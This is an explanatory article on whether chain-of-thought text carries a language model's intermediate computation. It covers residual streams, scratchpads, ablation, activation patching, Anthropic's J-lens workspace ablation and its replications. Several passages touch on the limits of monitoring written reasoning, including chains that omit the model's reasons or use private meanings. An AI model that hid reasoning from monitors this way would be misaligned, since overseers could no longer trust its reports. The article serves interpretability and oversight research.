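# Chain-of-thought reasoning as a way of moving a model's computation into readable text

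## How a language model computes and what written reasoning adds

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes as text before it gives its final answer. When a model answers directly, any intermediate results stay inside the network as numbers. Many researchers hold that writing the steps moves part of the computation into text that people can inspect. This matters to AI developers because a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can catch only what that reasoning contains.

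### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in a sequence of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Each run is called a forward pass and produces one token.

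Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer. A forward pass through a transformer starts by turning each token into a vector, a long list of numbers (12,288 of them in GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020). The vector then goes up through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. Attention reads the vectors at the current token and at earlier tokens, and brings information from them to the current position. A feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector; both add to it. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), slightly simplified, the vector for token i after layer l is

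h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

where a is the output of attention and f the output of the feed-forward network. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, all layers communicate through it, and what one layer adds stays there until another layer removes it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

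The numbers the network computes during a pass are its activations. The usual account is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews the evidence for this account. In one case, researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. When they held that feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. On this account, an intermediate result such as "the subtotal is 24" is a pattern that one layer writes into the residual stream and a later layer reads.

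Designers fix the number of layers before training. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, list 96 for GPT-3, 61 for DeepSeek-V3 and 126 for the largest Llama 3 model. Each token passes through the same number of layers, whether it completes a nursery rhyme or a long sum. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, suggested that the models of the time did badly at long addition and at predicting a program's output partly because they could not use more computation on a harder problem before answering.

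Information also moves only upward through the layers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that attention at each layer reads the states that the layer below produced at the current position and all earlier ones. A result that first appears at layer 40 is therefore available to layers 41 and above, at this token or later ones, but never to layer 5.

### What a written step changes

Writing a token gets round this limit, because the token comes out of the last layer and goes back into the first as part of the input to every later pass. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call the written text a form of working memory in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes. They point out that it is the only way information can get from later layers back to earlier ones.

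In a small word problem, a school buys 4 boxes of 6 pens, gives away 9, and shares the rest equally among 3 classes. How many pens does each class get? The working is 4 × 6 = 24, then 24 − 9 = 15, then 15 ÷ 3 = 5.

Suppose first that the model has to answer directly, so the next token must be "5". If it follows the three steps, it has to fit them into one pass through its layers. One layer has to write a pattern for 24 into the residual stream. A higher layer has to read that pattern, subtract 9 and write a pattern for 15, and a still higher layer has to divide by 3. The model might compute 24 at an earlier position, at the word "pens", and move it to the final position through attention. This saves no layers, because the subtraction still has to happen above the layer where 24 appeared. Both 24 and 15 exist only as activations, so the reader sees only the answer. If the model had printed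 "4", the text wouldn't show which step went wrong.

When the model writes out its working, no single pass has to do more than one piece of arithmetic. The pass that produces "24" does the multiplication. Every later pass then receives "24" at its first layer, so the pass that produces "15" can use all its layers for the subtraction. The same goes for the division. Both intermediate results are in the text, where later passes can use them and people can read them.

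Some of the computation still happens inside the model. The model does each multiplication or subtraction in its activations, and it also interprets "gives away" as a subtraction there. A bigger problem for the claim is that later passes can still use attention to read the residual stream at earlier positions after the model writes a token. The state at the position of "24" may hold more than the printed number, and could already contain a first attempt at 15. When the model writes "5", the information it needed could therefore have come from at least two places, the written text or the earlier activations, and the transcript would look the same in either case.

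A token also carries much less information than a vector. If the model gives 24 a probability of 70% and 26 a probability of 30%, and then writes "24", the text doesn't show that 26 was also likely. Nye and colleagues considered this an advantage, because forcing each intermediate state into a definite token should stop small numerical errors from building up. But a wrong token becomes input to everything after it.

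### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Nye and colleagues called their version of the method a scratchpad. They trained models on examples in which the steps of a calculation, such as the carried digits in 29 + 57, came before the answer. A model trained this way evaluated 50.7% of polynomials correctly, compared with 31.8% for the same model trained to answer directly. For addition, they trained models on numbers of up to eight digits and tested them on numbers with nine and ten digits. Models without the scratchpad failed completely, while models with it improved steadily as model size increased.

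Chain-of-thought prompting followed within weeks and needed no training. In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a few worked examples in the prompt were enough to elicit written reasoning. In one test question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the examples contained only answers, the model gave 27. When they also showed the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gave the correct answer, 9. The gains appeared only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more, and were largest on harder problems. On single-step problems, written working helped very little or made results worse, as one would expect if it helps by carrying results from one step to the next.

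Wei and colleagues also ran two controls to help explain why the method works. In one, the model wrote a row of dots instead of the steps before its answer, which gave it extra passes but no content. In the other, it wrote the steps after the answer, too late to use them. In both, the model did about as well as when it answered directly. However, *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models reason, describes later experiments in which models solved some complex tasks with meaningless filler tokens, so extra passes can apparently help even when the text has no content.

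Developers now train reasoning models to write extended reasoning before they answer or act, and this training has replaced prompting as the main source of long chains. According to Korbak and colleagues, it rewards the final answer and mostly does not score the chain itself, so the text changes in whatever way helps the model reach rewarded answers. They compare the chain to activations, which training also shapes only through their effect on the result. Chains produced this way are therefore more likely than prompted ones to be useful to the model, but less likely to be written for a reader.

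### Three claims in one

The idea that written reasoning moves computation into readable text contains three separate claims:

- The text can carry intermediate results that later steps then use.
- For long enough computations, the text must carry them.
- A reader can understand what the text carries.

One way to test whether a written result affects the model's answer is to change it. In the pens problem, one could change "24" to "30" in the written working and let the model continue. If the answer becomes 7, the model took the number from the text. If it stays at 5, the model reached the answer some other way, and the written number had no effect at that point. Both outcomes are plausible. Pan and colleagues report work on a Llama 2 model which found that, while the model followed a step-by-step procedure, it was also working on the problem directly from the question, and the two computations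 merged in later layers. A single edit that changed the answer would show that a model can use a result from the text, but not how often it does so, which may differ between tasks and between models.

The claim that text must carry intermediate results applies only to computations too long to fit into one pass through the model's fixed number of layers. The pens problem almost certainly fits into one pass for a current model. Models often write out steps they don't need, and Korbak and colleagues distinguish this propensity from necessity. The distinction matters to anyone who relies on the text, because further training could remove the propensity, but the need to write out longer computations will remain unless the architecture changes.

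The layer argument does not guarantee that a reader can understand the text. A model could use ordinary words with private meanings, and its chain would then be necessary to the model but useless to a reader. Korbak and colleagues think this is unlikely at present because models first learn from human writing and tend to keep using words as people do. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, make a similar argument but add that it would weaken if developers greatly scaled up reasoning training. They also note that "interpretable" has no precise technical definition yet, so their measure of hidden computation depends on someone first deciding which parts count as readable. Even a chain in plain English can be incomplete, for example if it sets out the arithmetic correctly but omits why the model chose to do it.

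### Ablation and activation patching

Most of the evidence about what happens inside the network comes from two kinds of intervention. One is ablation, which removes part of a model's internals during a run, usually by overwriting activations with zeros or their average over many inputs. The experimenter then checks which abilities the model has lost.

If ablating part of a model removes an ability, the model presumably needed something in that part, but ablation doesn't identify precisely what. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the same activations can hold a sentence's language, its topic and a particular fact, and that zeroing them destroys all three. Zero is also an arbitrary value for the network, so some of the damage may come from giving later layers a kind of input that never occurred in training.

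Activation patching copies activations from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another prompt that differs in some chosen respect. The experimenter then checks whether the output shifts towards what the first prompt would have produced. *PatchLens* (2026) uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If activations from the first prompt make the model complete the second with "Paris", those activations were sufficient to produce the change in that context.

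Patching can identify what a set of activations holds if the pair of prompts is well chosen. Suppose a second version of the pens problem has 10 boxes of 3 pens, and an experimenter copies activations from that run into the original. If the copied activations hold the product, 30, the patched model should answer 7. If they hold only the number of boxes, it will multiply 10 by 6 and answer 17. The direction of copying also matters, because a component can pass the test in one direction and fail it in the other. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that copying activations from a working run into a corrupted one tests whether they are enough to restore a behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether the behaviour needs them.

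Interactions between components complicate both methods. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show that patching one place at a time generally cannot reveal whether a component's effect stays the same when another component changes. Patching two places together made the interaction they were looking for more than ten times as visible in 171 of 185 runs on three models. In the one well-studied circuit where they measured the change in effect directly, it was small, at 2.62% of the effect's typical size in the median run.

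A more immediate worry is that written text could act as a backup. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention components that normally contribute little to a task but take over when an experimenter ablates the ones that usually do it. When Anthropic suppressed an internal workspace in 2026, performance on maths held up far better with written steps than with direct answers. This fits the natural reading, that the text was carrying the results, but it also fits a model that normally keeps its results in activations and uses the text only when those activations fail. Correct answers after ablation show that what remains, including the text, is enough to reach the answer. An experimenter has to change the text to find out whether an undamaged model uses it.

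## Anthropic's experiment on suppressing a model's internal workspace

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) identified a set of internal directions that correspond to words the model could say, and showed that silent multi-step reasoning depends on them. They then removed the most active of these directions to see which abilities the model lost. The very long paper reports the result on written maths in only two sentences, and what we can conclude from it depends on exactly what the team removed.

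The term "workspace" comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain's specialist systems work mostly in isolation, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared channel that all of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something with the same function in language models, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and took no position on whether a model experiences anything. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, distinguishes this workspace from a chain of thought because the workspace is in the model's activations, where the model can use a concept without writing it down.

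### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, attaches words to directions in an activation vector by measuring how a small change in the vector would affect what the model says, either immediately or later. Take the vector h(i, l), at token i after layer l. A small change to it passes up through the remaining layers and alters the final vectors at that position and at every later one. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that records how much each number in a final vector changes for a small change in each number of the earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

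J(l) = average of ∂h(j, L) / ∂h(i, l), over prompts, positions i and positions j ≥ i

Here L is the last layer, and each layer l has one matrix. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J(l) and then apply the model's usual conversion from a final vector to token probabilities:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(l) h))

Norm rescales the vector, the matrix W gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of the tokens that this activation, on average, makes the model more likely to output. Each token also has a direction at each layer l, called its J-lens vector, which is the token's row in the matrix W J(l).

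The averaging is meant to separate a concept from its use in one particular prompt. If a prompt asks how many legs a spider has, the activation for "spider" raises the probability of "8". Across a thousand unrelated prompts, that effect should mostly cancel out, leaving the activation's general tendency to make the model say "spider".

Older methods are worse than the J-lens at finding intermediate results. The logit lens leaves out J(l) and applies the final conversion directly to a middle layer, which often gives nonsense in the earlier layers. The tuned lens uses a conversion that researchers fit to the model's eventual output, so it tends to skip to the final answer. On one prompt with the hidden intermediate "Mars" and the answer "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from about 38% of the way up the network, while the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red".

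A model's vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so adding enough J-lens vectors together could reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the J-space to activations that can be built by adding a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. They chose this number by approximating activations with more and more J-lens vectors until another one helped no more than a random direction would. The median count through the middle layers was about 25. These vectors explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained. Much of the rest appears to be low-level bookkeeping, such as whether the current token is the first digit of a page range in a citation.

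There are fewer than 25 separate ideas, because several directions often represent one idea. When the model read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the J-space at any point, and one or two at any layer. But the model is unusually sensitive to this small part of its activations. In the middle layers, the next feed-forward network amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones.

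Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the network's depth. J-lens readings are mostly noise up to about layer 38. From there to about layer 92 they contain concepts relevant to the task, and after that they mainly show the next word. The team can't say whether the earliest layers lack such concepts or the lens fails to detect them. The lens also has no vector for a concept that takes several tokens to write, so "blackmail" shows up only as "black".

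### Evidence that silent reasoning uses the J-space

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires an intermediate result, "spider", that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens showed "spider" at the middle layers. This alone would not show that the model used it, so Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for "ant". They measured how much of the activation lay along each of the two J-lens vectors, exchanged the two amounts and left everything else unchanged:

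h′ = h + V(c′ − c)

V contains the two vectors, c contains the two amounts, and c′ contains the same amounts in reverse order. After they made this change at every token position, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated the swap on 50 two-step factual prompts, each time picking a random replacement from the same category. The answer changed to fit the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models they tested, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate step ("spider" for "ant") took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer ("8" for "6"). This suggests that the first swap changes the reasoning and not just the answer. If it worked only because the "spider" vector contained a little of "8", both swaps should start to work at the same depth.

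The team also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. For 90 prompts, they built a representation of the intermediate result without using the J-lens, by averaging activations over other prompts that implied the same concept. They then split it into a part inside the J-space, which explained only 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder changed it in 28%. When they also held the relevant J-space values fixed, so that swapping the remainder could not affect them, it changed the answer in only 6%. This is good evidence that the model uses the J-space copy of an intermediate result it doesn't write out, at least in short factual questions.

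The closest case to written maths is a calculation that the model has to do in one pass: (4 + 17) * 2 + 7. Opus 4.5 correctly answers 49. At the final token, the J-lens showed the intermediate results in the order the calculation requires. 21 reached the top of the ranking at about layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the last few layers. Activation patching gave the same depths without relying on the lens. Gurnee and colleagues added a vector that changed 21 to another value, one layer at a time, and the model's answer changed only when they added it around layer 71. For 42, the answer changed around layer 79.

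Swaps on Sonnet 4.5 showed that later steps operate on these intermediate values. When the team swapped 21 for 63, the model's top answer became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. When they swapped 42 for 63, it became 70, which is 63 + 7. Swapping 4 and 17, the numbers given in the prompt, had essentially no effect, so the team concluded that the first addition happens outside the J-space.

The J-space can also hold a calculation unrelated to the text the model is writing. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the J-lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven", and the model copied the sentence as usual. But the space had limited capacity. When the model also had to concentrate on a second subject, such as citrus fruits, the answer reached the top five in the J-lens ranking in 72% of trials, compared with 95% with the arithmetic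 alone. With so little capacity, a model would benefit from storing intermediate results elsewhere.

Many tasks don't need the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Both tasks depended on the passage's language, but only the question about authors required using that information in a way the passage itself did not call for. They call the unaffected kind of processing automatic. They acknowledge that they cannot predict whether a new task will be automatic, which makes the maths result harder to interpret.

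### How the ablation worked

The swaps changed one concept at a time. For the ablation, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed whatever was most active in the J-space, whatever the task. At each token position, the procedure was:

1. Run the model normally and note the ten tokens it considers most probable as the next token.
2. At each layer in a chosen band, find the ten J-lens vectors with the strongest activation.
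3. Spare any vector whose token is on the list from step 1.
4. Remove the activation's component along each of the others, then let the pass continue.

Removing an activation h's component along a J-lens vector means replacing h with h − (h · u)u, where u is the vector scaled to length 1. The part of h perpendicular to u stays the same.

The experiment includes step 3 because J-lens vectors also help produce the next word, especially in the late layers. Without the exemption, the ablation, which was meant to impair only reasoning, could make the model fail by stopping it from saying an answer it had already worked out.

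The team used three strengths, called light, medium and heavy, which differed only in how many layers the band covered. Each removed up to ten directions at a position. This removes only part of the J-space, although Anthropic describes it as deleting the J-space entirely. About 25 directions are typically active, so many of the weaker ones survive, as do any that step 3 protects. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research on language models at Google DeepMind, adds in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that removing a J-lens vector removes only a fraction of the concept, because the vector only approximates the direction the model uses.

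The ablation was still strong enough to stop silent reasoning. The heavy version reduced accuracy on the two-step factual prompts from nearly perfect to close to zero. At most positions in a collection of general documents, the ablation disturbed the model's prediction far less than it did on the two-step prompts. The predictions that changed tended to depend on something the model had to infer from the context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of a botanist behind a species name. The ablated model still wrote a plausible next word, but a more generic one.

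As a control, the team removed random directions over the same layers as the medium ablation. They describe this control only for the two-step prompts and general text, not for the comparison of the fourteen tasks.

### Results on fourteen tasks

Gurnee and colleagues then ran Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks at all three suppression strengths, and ran the intact Haiku 4.5 for comparison with a smaller model. GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems like the pens problem, counts as two of the fourteen tasks because Sonnet did it both with and without written steps.

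| Effect of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost none, even when heavy | MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions); odd-one-out; SQuAD (finding the answer in a passage); classifying sentiment; CoLA (judging whether a sentence is acceptable English) |
| Score falls well below the intact Haiku 4.5 | Two-step factual questions; TriviaQA (trivia questions with no options); completing analogies; decoding a Caesar cipher; summarising; translating; writing sonnets |
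| Substantially more robust with written steps than without | GSM8K with a chain of thought, compared with GSM8K answered directly |

According to the team, the surviving tasks need only simple classification, comparison or recall, while the others require the model to produce something based on what it has inferred. The results in the table also fit a simpler distinction, since most of the surviving tasks include the possible answers in the question or let the model copy the answer from a passage, while the others require it to produce the answer itself. The exemption for probable next tokens may contribute to this pattern. On a multiple-choice question, the ten most probable tokens probably include all the options, so the ablation would spare the J-lens vector for every answer the model could give.

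The results appear only in a bar chart of scores relative to the intact Sonnet 4.5. The text gives no GSM8K accuracy, either with written steps or with direct answers, and describes the difference only as substantial. It is therefore unclear whether written steps preserved nearly all of the model's ability or just much more than direct answering did.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the difference as the model "externalizing onto the page" what it would otherwise have had to carry in the J-space, so that it depended less on an internal store. They also suggest that writing tokens and reading them back may be one of the ways a model computes with its workspace. This would let the model take an unlimited number of steps, though each token would carry only a little information.

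Two features of the result support this. The model, the problems and the type of ablation were the same in both conditions, so the difference can't come from maths being unusually easy to do without the J-space. It is also surprising that written maths survived, because a worked solution is a long text that the model has to produce itself, and the ablated model did badly on other tasks of that kind, such as summaries and sonnets.

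When the model calculated (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, swapping the intermediate result, 21, in the J-space changed the answer, but swapping 4 or 17 did not. The pattern was less clear for 7, where a swap had some effect but not enough to change the top answer. If the model had first written "4 + 17 = 21", it could have read 21 from the text and might have been able to use it without the J-space, though this is only an extrapolation from one prompt.

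### Other explanations for the maths result

Gurnee and colleagues offer no other explanation for the difference, but several others are possible given their procedure. Their experiments do not test the ones discussed here.

The exemption for probable next tokens is the most serious problem. If the ablated model answers the pens problem directly, its most probable next tokens are candidates for the final answer, such as 5, 4 and 6. The exemption protects these, but probably not the intermediate results, 24 and 15, so the ablation can remove them. If the model writes out the steps instead, "24" is the most probable next token just before the model writes it, so the ablation leaves the vector for 24 alone. The same happens with 15 and 5. The exemption therefore protects each result as the model works it out, but only if the model is about to write it down.

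The two conditions therefore did not really get the same ablation. With written steps, the model may still have been using the J-space for its arithmetic, because the contents it needed were exempt. This is partly what externalisation means, since the model outputs a written result instead of having to store it internally, but it weakens the conclusion. The experiment would show that a model can still produce a number when the ablation exempts that number, which is less interesting than showing that it can manage without its workspace.

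However, the exemption doesn't always cover the numbers a calculation uses. When the model has written "24 − 9 =", the most probable next token is 15. The number 24 is no longer a likely next token, so the ablation removes its J-lens vector if it is among the ten most active. If the model still gets 15, it must have obtained 24 without that vector. It could have done so from the written text, because the token enters at the bottom of the network and the J-lens finds almost nothing to remove in the first third of the layers. The ablation therefore interferes somewhat with how the model retrieves its inputs, even if it interferes little with how it produces results.

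Researchers could test how much the exemption matters by dropping it and ablating only the early part of the workspace, roughly layers 38 to 54. In a separate experiment, Gurnee and colleagues removed the vector for a concept such as "France" at these layers, and the model could still name the country that a sentence implied. Removing it at later layers made the model less likely to say the word. This early ablation should therefore damage reasoning without stopping the model from saying numbers. If written maths still held up much better than direct answers, the exemption would not be the reason.

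#### Easy steps

The steps in GSM8K may also be too easy to need the J-space. Most are a single operation on small numbers, and Sonnet 4.5 seems to have added 4 and 17 without it. When the team replaced one number word with another in prompts about numbers, none of the 48 swaps at normal strength changed the answer to match, while 42 of 48 worked for countries. The team says that the model might compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or that the J-lens vectors for number words might be a poor match for how the model represents them. If the match is poor, the ablation would also miss some of what it was meant to remove from a maths problem.

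This explanation overlaps with externalisation, since a problem may split into easy steps because the result of each one is in the text for the next to use. But externalisation is about where the model keeps its results, while this explanation is about how hard each pass is. Varying the size of the steps would separate the two. If the difficulty of each pass is the cause, an ablated model should do well on one-step problems even when it answers directly. It should do badly with written steps if each step contains two or three operations, even though it still writes down every result that the next step needs.

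Familiarity could have a similar effect. GSM8K solutions follow a standard pattern, and models' training data includes a lot of worked arithmetic. For an ablated model, writing such a solution may be more like continuing a Spanish passage than reasoning about an unfamiliar question. Someone could test this with problems whose solutions take an unusual form.

#### More passes and more chances

Writing out a solution gives the model dozens of passes. If the ablation causes a mistake halfway through, the model may notice and correct it. It may also restate a number several times, so that one bad pass does less damage. A short direct answer takes very few passes, so the model has hardly any chance to do either.

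The ablation applies at every position, so a longer answer also has more places to go wrong. If a solution has five steps and the ablation spoils each one 5% of the time, a model that makes no corrections would get through all five in only 77% of cases. To reach 90%, the failure rate would have to be about 2% per step. So if written maths stayed close to normal, either the ablation did very little harm to each step or the model often recovered from its errors. The first would favour externalisation or easy steps as the explanation, and the second would suggest that written reasoning is robust mainly because it allows second attempts. It should be possible to tell which happened from the transcripts, but Gurnee and colleagues do not report how often the ablated model corrected itself.

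The extra passes could also help regardless of the text's content, through the activations they leave behind, since most of what those activations contain lies outside the J-space. A useful control would be to have the ablated model write Wei and colleagues' row of dots before answering. The dots did not help intact models in 2022, but that result may not hold for a much newer, ablated model.

#### Different starting points

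The chart shows scores relative to the intact model, so readers can't see how well the model did to begin with. Models usually solve fewer maths word problems when they answer directly than when they write out their steps. If Sonnet 4.5 was already near the limit of what it can do in one pass, almost any damage, to a workspace or not, would have hurt its direct answers more than its answers with written steps. Removing random directions while the model did GSM8K with and without written steps would have tested this. If written steps protected the model equally well against random damage, the result would be weak evidence about the J-space in particular.

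GSM8K is also the only one of the fourteen tasks that the team ran both with and without written reasoning. The two-step factual questions would have been a cleaner test. The swaps had already shown that the model depends on the J-space to answer them, and the intact model gets nearly all of them right without writing anything. The ablated model could write "The animal that spins webs is a spider" and then give the number of legs. If its accuracy rose from near zero to near normal, that would remove many of the doubts about starting points and about how the model represents numbers.

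### Whether the ablated model read its own text

None of these explanations settles whether the model took its intermediate results from the steps it had written. Gurnee and colleagues report no test in which they changed those steps during the ablation.

A preliminary result suggests that ablation might make reading harder for the model. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a test that Jack Lindsey, who supervised the Anthropic project, devised in response to their comments. The model saw sequences in which the first word determined the last. For example, a sequence that started with "violin" always ended with "river". With the J-space ablated, the model could still complete a sequence when the two words were adjacent, but it did worse as the number of words between them grew.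 In a maths solution, the model often has to use a number that it wrote a sentence or more earlier. If ablation makes it hard to use earlier words in general, it is more surprising that written maths survives ablation, and other explanations, such as the exemption, become more plausible.

The comparison is loose. The word test requires the model to remember an arbitrary rule as well as the first word, and the commentary gives no numbers for the test. A written solution also tends to repeat its results just before using them. In "24 − 9 =", the 24 is only a few tokens before the point where the model uses it.

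Changing "24" to "30" in the pens problem for both an ablated model and an intact one would settle the matter more directly. If both then usually answered 7, they would have been relying on the number in the text all along. If the ablated model answered 7 much more often than the intact one, the text would be mainly a backup. If neither usually answered 7, the written steps would be helping for some other reason.

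The experiment would need many problems, and the experimenter would have to make the change at a point where the model doesn't detect and correct the error. Other researchers could run the experiment without access to Claude's internals, because Anthropic has released code for the J-lens that works on open-weight models.

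## Repeat attempts and other ablation studies

Since Anthropic published its workspace paper in July 2026, other researchers have rebuilt the J-lens on several open-weight models. In the larger models, removing J-space directions does more damage than removing random directions. But none of the replications discussed here repeated the comparison between maths with and without written steps, so the evidence from that comparison still comes from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Studies that removed attention components rather than J-space directions found that written reasoning can fail as badly as direct answering, or worse.

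### Rebuilding the J-space on open-weight models

Anthropic sent Neel Nanda an advance draft of its global workspace paper to review, and he, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tested it on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda says that the core claims replicated and that he is persuaded models have an internal working memory. The individual results were more mixed. Swapping one concept for another only weakly changed what Qwen reported, and telling it to think about something had a moderate effect on what the lens showed. The multilingual experiments worked both for reading concepts and for changing them.

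The experiments closest to maths replicated less well. Arithmetic failed to replicate, which Nanda attributes to experimenter error or a weaker model. On two-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate step had some effect, but swapping the answer always had a larger one. On Claude, the intermediate swap had taken effect earlier than the answer swap, which suggests that it changed the reasoning itself. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could handle were too easy. Many used pairs such as France and Paris, whose representations may be so closely related that changing one partly changes the other.

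The replication did not include the fourteen-task ablation, so it did not test the difference between written and direct maths. It did include one small ablation on Qwen, whose vocabulary has single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does this mean". The J-lens showed these tokens when the model read puns, lines of verse and other ambiguous sentences. Pushing the activations away from these tokens made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun or a poem, but removing their J-lens vectors had very little effect. This fits Nanda's warning that removing a J-lens vector leaves part of the concept behind. Some of the tasks that Sonnet 4.5 could still do after ablation, including written maths, may therefore have relied on concepts that the ablation only weakened.

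*JLence*, a less formal replication published as a code repository, found no special role for the J-space in reasoning. It rebuilt the method on a laptop and applied it to four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The lens itself worked, and when Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, was asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is, it showed "France" and "Paris" well before the last layers. But removing J-space directions from the chat version of that model reduced its performance on multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, compared with 31.8% for removing the same number of random directions.

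The author treats these two figures as indistinguishable and concludes that the damage was not selective. The results for simpler abilities, which shouldn't need a workspace, complicate that conclusion. They fell by 17.4% when the J-space was removed and by 42.9% when random directions were removed. So removing the J-space hurt reasoning about twice as much as it hurt the simpler abilities, while removing random directions hurt the simpler abilities more. That could be a weak version of the pattern in Claude, or noise.

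The method also differed from Anthropic's in ways that could hide an effect. Gurnee and colleagues chose new directions at each token position, while the 9B test removed the same 40 from every input, so it may have missed the ones that a particular problem used. To fit the calculation into the laptop's memory, the author also averaged the lens over only about 128 tokens, compared with 128,000 in the original. However, a version closer to Anthropic's, which picked directions separately for each input, also showed no such effect in the two smaller Qwen models. Their reasoning held up or even improved, and removing random directions did at least as much damage. The author suspects that only much larger models have a selective workspace.

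Two tests on 27-billion-parameter models give some support to this. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) examines role binding, which means keeping track of who or what fills each role, such as who gave a present and who received it. In Gemma-3-27B, removing ten J-lens vectors chosen for each input reduced the model's margin in favour of the correct binding by 28–33%, depending on which of three lenses supplied the vectors. Removing random subspaces of the same size had a smaller effect. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), Wang and Reid took questions that Qwen 3.6 27B had answered correctly and removed the ten J-lens directions that best reconstructed each activation. The model still got 64% right, compared with 97% when they removed the directions of ten random tokens.

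These two studies are better evidence than the laptop test because both chose directions to suit the input and compared them with matched controls. But ablation did much less damage than in Sonnet 4.5, which answered almost no two-step questions correctly after the heavy ablation. The reason isn't clear, because the tasks and layers differed as well as the models. The milder damage would also make it harder to repeat the maths comparison on these models. If an ablated model can still answer most questions directly, there is little lost accuracy for written steps to restore.

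### Rebuilding a deleted concept

Wang and Reid were mainly interested in looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before producing each token and so fit more steps into one forward pass. One model they studied, Ouro-2.6B, runs its 48 layers four times. Its developers trained it so that the state at the end of every loop could already be converted into a next token.

When Wang and Reid removed the J-lens direction for the concept a question was about, such as a country, in loops 2 to 4, Ouro kept 71% of its 42 correct answers. When they removed it in loop 2 alone, the model kept all 42, apparently because loops 3 and 4 rebuilt the concept. A related experiment shows this happening. Wang and Reid replaced one concept with another during loop 2 only. In the trials where the model still gave its original answer, the answer that matched the new concept had a median rank of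 7 among all tokens at the end of loop 2. By the end of loop 4, it had dropped to 44, and the original answer was back in first place.

A wider ablation prevented this recovery. When Wang and Reid removed ten directions in loop 2 instead of one, only 6 of the 42 answers survived. Anyone who tried only removing one direction would have concluded that loop 2 didn't matter.

The timing of an ablation also mattered. In these tests, Huginn-0125, another looped model, ran a block of four layers 16 times. Removing ten directions near the end of these repeats left none of its 28 answers correct, while removing them in an earlier stretch left 27 correct. Wang and Reid trace this to a limit of the lens, whose directions are valid only for about two repeats before the point it was fitted to. An ablation can therefore fail because the model repairs the damage or because the directions were wrong for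 that part of the computation, and only the first kind of failure is evidence about the model.

Written reasoning is also a kind of loop, since each token goes back into the first layer. Sonnet 4.5 could therefore also have recovered from the ablation by rebuilding what was removed. In the pens problem (4 boxes of 6 pens, minus 9, shared among 3 classes), suppose that the ablation removes 24 from the activations just as the model needs to subtract 9. The model could read "24" from its own working, or it could multiply 4 by 6 again, since the question is still in its context. If it multiplied again, the written "24" and the answer would both be correct, but the model would not have used the text to store anything.

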